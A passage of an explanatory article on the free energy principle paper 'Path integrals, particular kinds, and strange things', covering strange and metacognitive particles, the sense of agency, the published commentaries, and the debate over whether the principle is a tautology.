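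Both simulations are about a decade older than the classification. They help readers picture an agent that fulfils its own predictions or seeks information, but they do not test whether the classification is right or useful. The programmers supplied the six locations and the three hypotheses, and wrote the agents to reduce free energy. A test would have to start from the measured motion of a real thing. Researchers would then estimate which of its states influence which and how noisy they are, assign it to a kind, and check whether the kind predicts something that the measurements alone did not.

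### What the authors mean by "sentient"

The paper's abstract refers to "an elementary form of inference or sentience" and concludes that strange kinds "may be apt for describing sentient behaviour". Sentience here means that a thing responds to its sensations as if it were inferring their causes, including its own actions. The definition of a strange particle refers only to influences and noise, not to feeling or experience, so a simple machine with the right wiring could meet it.

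*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* also changed its wording of the claim about inference. In the original abstract of October 2022, strange particles "(look as if they) infer their own actions", which without the bracketed words is a plain statement that the particles infer. In the revision of June 2023, they "can be described as inferring their own actions", and the journal version kept this wording. The later phrase fits the mathematics better, because the lemmas show that an observer can apply a certain description, but not what, if anything, goes on in the particle besides its motion. The original and the revision both add that inferring their own actions gives strange particles "apparent autonomy or agency".

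## The commentaries and the work that followed, 2023 to 2026

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* drew at least thirteen commentaries, most of them published in volumes 47 and 48 of *Physics of Life Reviews* between October 2023 and March 2024. They came largely from people who already worked with the free energy principle. At least seven have an author who had published with Friston or Ramstead, and Da Costa, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote one of those seven. The main critics of the steady-state version did not contribute. Sakthivadivel and his co-authors do not seem to have published a joint reply, so answers to the objections have to come from the paper itself and from later work.

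Several commentators applied the classification to new areas. Shanna Dobson recast it in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. F. Kuchling treated it as a path towards formalising agency. Rahmjoo and Friedman (2023), in *A guided tour through the spaces of particular "minds"*, and Koudahl (2023), in *Unambiguous precision*, also contributed commentaries. Eluchans, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2023) discussed groups in *From particles to collectives*. By the definitions in *Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things*, a group with its own blanket is a particle, and its kind depends on the influences among the group's states, so a flock of strange birds could be an ordinary particle.

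Chris Fields and James Glazebrook state their claim in their title, "All quantum systems are strange". If that is true in the paper's sense of "strange", strangeness alone cannot distinguish sentient things from other things.

### Particles with beliefs about their beliefs

"Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things" describes a fish that believes food is delivered to its mouth and "is not aware it is the agent of its actions". The paper suggests that an agent might need beliefs about its own beliefs to recognise its agency. Da Costa and Lars Sandved-Smith developed this idea in *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, where they split a strange particle's internal states into two levels.

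| Part of the system | States on which its flow depends |
|---|---|
| External (η) | External, sensory, active |
| Sensory (s) | External, sensory, active |
| Active (a) | Sensory, active, both internal levels |
| Lower internal (μ₁) | Sensory, both internal levels |
| Higher internal (μ₂) | Sensory, higher internal |

(The numbering follows their later paper. The commentary numbers the levels the other way round.)

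The higher level influences the lower one directly, but the lower level can reach the higher one only through the particle's actions and senses. Once the sensory path is known, the higher level's path is independent of everything else in the system. An observer can then read the most likely higher-level path as encoding the belief

q(η, a, μ₁) = p(η, a, μ₁ | s)

As before, this requires different sensory paths to have different most likely internal paths.

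The belief is about μ₁, which supplies some of the parameters of the particle's belief about the outside world. Suppose the lower level encodes a bell curve for the temperature of a room. The higher level might then encode a belief about the uncertainty in that estimate, with probability 0.7 that the curve's standard deviation is 1 degree and 0.3 that it is 3 degrees. Da Costa and Sandved-Smith define a metacognitive particle as one that holds beliefs about beliefs, and they call every other particle cognitive. Their example is a person who suddenly cannot taste coffee, is surprised, and introspects and acts accordingly. Adding another level would give beliefs about beliefs about beliefs.

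The construction depends heavily on the absence of noise. If the higher level had fluctuations, they would pass directly to the lower level, and the two levels would remain related even after an observer knew the sensory path. Without noise, the higher level's belief about the lower level's path is certain once the starting state is known, just as a strange particle's belief about its past actions is.

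### Mental action and the sense of agency

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) extended the idea in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*. Earlier treatments defined every particle as cognitive. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa began by treating anything with a Markov blanket as a particle, but as a cognitive one only if its internal paths encode beliefs about external ones. This is an improvement because the mapping between blanket and internal paths can fail to exist.

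They then distinguish passive from active metacognition and give the two-level particle above as their example of the passive kind. In passive metacognition, the higher level can influence the lower only through the blanket the two levels share. Their equations don't match this definition, because in them the higher level can influence the lower one directly.

Active metacognition requires a particle inside a particle. The inner particle has its own blanket, with sensory and active states, and its external world is the lower-level internal states of the outer particle. The inner particle's internal states can therefore encode beliefs about all the parameters of the outer particle's beliefs, and its active states can change those parameters. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call such changes mental actions. One example is raising a belief's precision (the inverse of its variance), which modellers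 use to represent paying attention.

This arrangement also gives them a definition of the sense of agency. An ordinary fish-like strange particle has beliefs about its actions and its surroundings, but none about its own internal states, so it cannot represent the link between those states and what it does. The inner particle can. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa identify the sense of agency with its joint belief about lower-level internal paths and actions, and measure the strength of that sense by the mutual information between the two:

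I = D(q(μ₁, a) ‖ q(μ₁) q(a))

Suppose the inner particle assigns equal probability to two lower-level states. One encodes a probability of 0.9 that the hand is moving, and the other a probability of 0.1. The mutual information is then about 0.37, out of a possible 0.69. If both states encoded a probability of 0.5, the mutual information would be zero and the particle would have no sense of agency.

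Mutual information measures how closely two things are related, but not which causes the other. A sense of agency includes the belief that my intention moved my hand, but the formula would give the same number if the movement had produced the intention. So the measure captures a condition for the sense of agency, and something else would have to supply the direction of causation.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa make two testable predictions. They predict that the measure will correlate with people's behaviour in an experiment where participants move and watch to find out which square they control. They also expect to find groups of neurons whose activity starts the processes that adjust other neurons' responsiveness. To classify a real thing, researchers would estimate its equations of motion from recordings and check whether the pattern of influences fits. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa leave the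 exact conditions under which the nested beliefs exist, and simulations of them, for later work.

They also conjecture that every such particle has a "cognitive core". Each further layer adds complexity that better predictions have to justify, so the number of layers stays finite, and none of the particle's beliefs are about the innermost one. They suggest that if experience corresponds to what beliefs encode, a particle without metacognition might have experience but no sense of being separate from the world. They acknowledge that this assumption about experience is debated.

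Sandved-Smith also wrote a commentary, "Less is more: Strangeness affords flexibility", with the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. Its title presents the lack of influence of active states on internal states as an advantage.

### How much mind a strange particle has

Pagnoni (2023), in *An exciting path ahead*, equates strange particles with sentient beings. He argues that such a being must have beliefs about the consequences of its own actions, and therefore a sense of self that extends over time. This goes further than "Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things". According to its passage about the fish, a strange particle does not know that its actions are its own.

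Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2023), in *From physics to sentience*, object that "Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things" leaves the words "autonomy" and "agency" unclear. They say it uses the two interchangeably, although a system driven by meaningful internal dynamics differs from one that plans towards goals it explicitly represents. The abstract's phrase "apparent autonomy or agency" supports their complaint. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa later defined a particle as having agency if its active paths depend on its internal paths, a definition that a thermostat meets even though it doesn't plan.

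Sheikhbahaee and colleagues object to "sentience" on similar grounds. The paper quotes the physicists Werner Heisenberg and David Bohm on consciousness, but does not explain how consciousness relates to the sentience it attributes to strange particles. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues would call a system sentient if information matters to it as good or bad for its own persistence, but they think consciousness probably needs much more, including a complex network that builds an integrated model of the world. They warn that attributing sentience to "particles" invites the panpsychism that the paper's authors reject. They also worry that describing goals in "as if" terms could suggest that the values of conscious beings are not real.

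The authors' argument against panpsychism does not remove the first worry, because it concerns inert particles and the commentators are worried about strange ones. Even a simple machine could be strange, so the definition needs another condition to separate sentient things from others. Solms (2023), in *Is there something it is like to be a strange particle?*, put the question in the terms philosophers use for conscious experience.

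Albarracin (2024), in *Comment on “Path integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things”*, considers strange particles promising for the study of consciousness, especially when they are deeply nested. But she describes their active states as "not directly influenced by internal states", which reverses the original paper's definition. In that paper, internal states influence active states, but active states do not directly influence internal ones. A particle whose internal states did not directly influence its actions would lack the link that makes it look like an agent.

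She also matches the kinds of particle to forms of resilience. Inert particles resist disturbance, active ones return to their usual states after it, and the noise in dissipative ones lets them change. Strange particles combine resistance with the ability to change. The match is loose, since a thermometer is close to inert in the paper's sense but follows changes in temperature rather than resisting them.

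Her point about timescales fits the mathematics better. An observer who watches something on a fast timescale may see fluctuations that average out on a slower one. So the same thing can be dissipative in one description and conservative in another, and its kind depends partly on the scale at which someone models it.

### Physics terms and changing organisms

Sheikhbahaee and colleagues also object to the paper's use of terms from physics. In mechanics, "generalised coordinates" are any convenient set of variables for describing a system. For a pendulum, the angle of the string can replace the horizontal and vertical positions of the weight. In the paper, the term refers to a state and its derivatives. The commentators accept that the usage is consistent but recommend another name or a clear explanation of the difference.

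The commentators make the same complaint about the sentence "the Lagrangian plays the role of an action", which they expect to make most physicists frown. They partly acknowledge the answer to this, which is that the paper also gives the usual definition of the action as an integral of the Lagrangian, and the two coincide in its generalised coordinates. The wording makes the paper harder for physicists to read, but it does not invalidate the derivations.

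Sheikhbahaee and colleagues raise a more serious objection about time. The paper assumes that the flow "does not change over some relevant time interval", and they ask how much change would count and which intervals are relevant. They also doubt that a Taylor series can follow systems that wander between patterns of behaviour on several scales, and suggest that some systems would need periodic terms as well.

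How long a list of derivatives remains a good approximation to a path is a separate problem from how long the flow itself stays the same. The 2024 theory of generalised coordinates by Da Costa and colleagues gives conditions for the approximation to hold, but does not supply an interval for any particular organism. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa avoid this first problem by treating whole paths as random objects, without listing derivatives. The second problem remains however the path is written.

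It also limits what the change to paths offers enactivists such as Di Paolo and Thompson, who see living things as continually remaking themselves. Pagnoni argues that the new version accommodates some of their critique because it no longer requires a steady state, and organisms can change dramatically in structure and function while remaining the same individual. But a caterpillar turning into a butterfly also changes its laws of motion. One could describe each separately, but describing the transformation would require a theory of how flows change.

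Pagnoni also finds the new version easier to reconcile with the enactivists' suspicion of inner representations. He takes a living thing's "representations" to be just probability landscapes that constrain its paths, without needing a central controller to consult them.

Fernandez Leon and Arlego (2024), in *Does a strange particle depend on its permanent non-equilibrium?*, find it unclear how strange particles stay out of equilibrium when their environment changes. An animal does this by eating and spending energy, but the definition of a strange particle requires nothing similar. A particle whose states simply ran down could satisfy the conditions on influences and noise. The theory describes how a thing moves given its flow, but not how the thing maintains that flow, which is left for biology to explain.

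### "As if" and the charge of tautology

If the theory takes a thing's persistence as given, one may ask what it adds by calling the thing's motion inference. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in a 2023 online post that the free energy principle is a tautology and therefore cannot be tested. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends it by comparison with the principles of mechanics, distinguishing the mathematical consistency of such a principle from the fact that real systems appear to obey theories derived from it. On this view, researchers test a theory mainly by weighing how well data support particular models.

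The comparison with mechanics helps only if the particular models exclude something. In the online discussion, defenders of the principle distinguished it from active inference, a modelling approach that adds the assumptions that an agent has beliefs about the future and chooses actions with low expected free energy. But when a participant asked for an example of a thing that keeps itself stable without being an active inference agent, it emerged that a defender had counted even a room with a heater and a mechanical thermostat as such an agent. This makes it hard to see what the added assumptions exclude.

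Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, accept much of the criticism. They write that an object can conform to the principle without literally performing inference. They call describing the object as performing inference "a useful explanatory fiction", which the object itself "may or may not" entertain.

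They are also open about the step that looks empty. Their derivation assumes a steady state, as the older version did. Near its most probable state, an object's internal states drift towards higher probability:

dμ = ∇ ln p(μ, b) dt + noise

They stipulate that D, the distance between belief and posterior, vanishes, on the ground that it is "a tautology" that the two should be equal. The drift is then the same as a descent on free energy:

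dμ = −∇F dt + noise

(The first equation in their paper has the opposite sign, which would push the object towards improbable states.) They call the move "seemingly vacuous", but argue that it lets a modeller make useful claims. One such claim is that a thing's existence is evidence about its environment, because the environment probably has to be a certain way for the thing to exist as it does.

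They describe the principle as an inversion of the usual reasoning that an object persists because it is stable. On their account, an object is stable, as the thing it is, because it persists. This confirms that the theory is not meant to answer Fernandez Leon and Arlego's question.

They also claim that free energy is easier to calculate than the full interaction between an object and its surroundings. This is true when the belief has a simple form that only approximates the posterior, but then D is generally not zero and the second equation holds only approximately. A modeller who stipulates that D is zero has to know the exact posterior, which is the hard part of the calculation. So the principle doesn't save effort when it is used as a tautology.

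The 2025 paper is clearer than much earlier work about who holds the generative model. It belongs to the scientist, while internal states look as if they encode only a belief about external states. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that much of the literature says the brain also encodes the generative model, and they concede that this would arguably confuse a scientist's map with the territory it describes.

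They also say that because internal states are hidden, "we can in principle tell any story that we like about them", if observable evidence supports it well enough. That condition matters because several stories could fit the same behaviour. For brains, at least, researchers don't have to rely on behaviour alone. They can record activity inside the brain and use it to compare the inference story with its rivals.

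Alongside these concessions, the paper makes the very strong claim that any process of modelling consistent with the laws of physics must conform to the principle, which therefore sets limits on what can count as a model. The argument for a useful fiction shows that a modeller can describe a thing that has a suitable blanket as an estimator of its surroundings. This does not establish the stronger claim, because one can accept that description without accepting that every model must have such a blanket.

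Friston takes a firmer position in *The Physics of 'As If'*, a response to Michael Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*. Kirchhoff argues that the brain performs inference only in an idealised description of it. Friston replies that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence that is exact at a suitable scale. He compares it to treating the Moon as a sphere, which he considers exact for describing its orbit but inadequate for landing on it. The comparison supports the choice of scale. However, the simple description of the Moon also predicts where it will be next week, whereas describing a brain as performing inference predicts nothing new until a modeller specifies the brain's beliefs or preferences.
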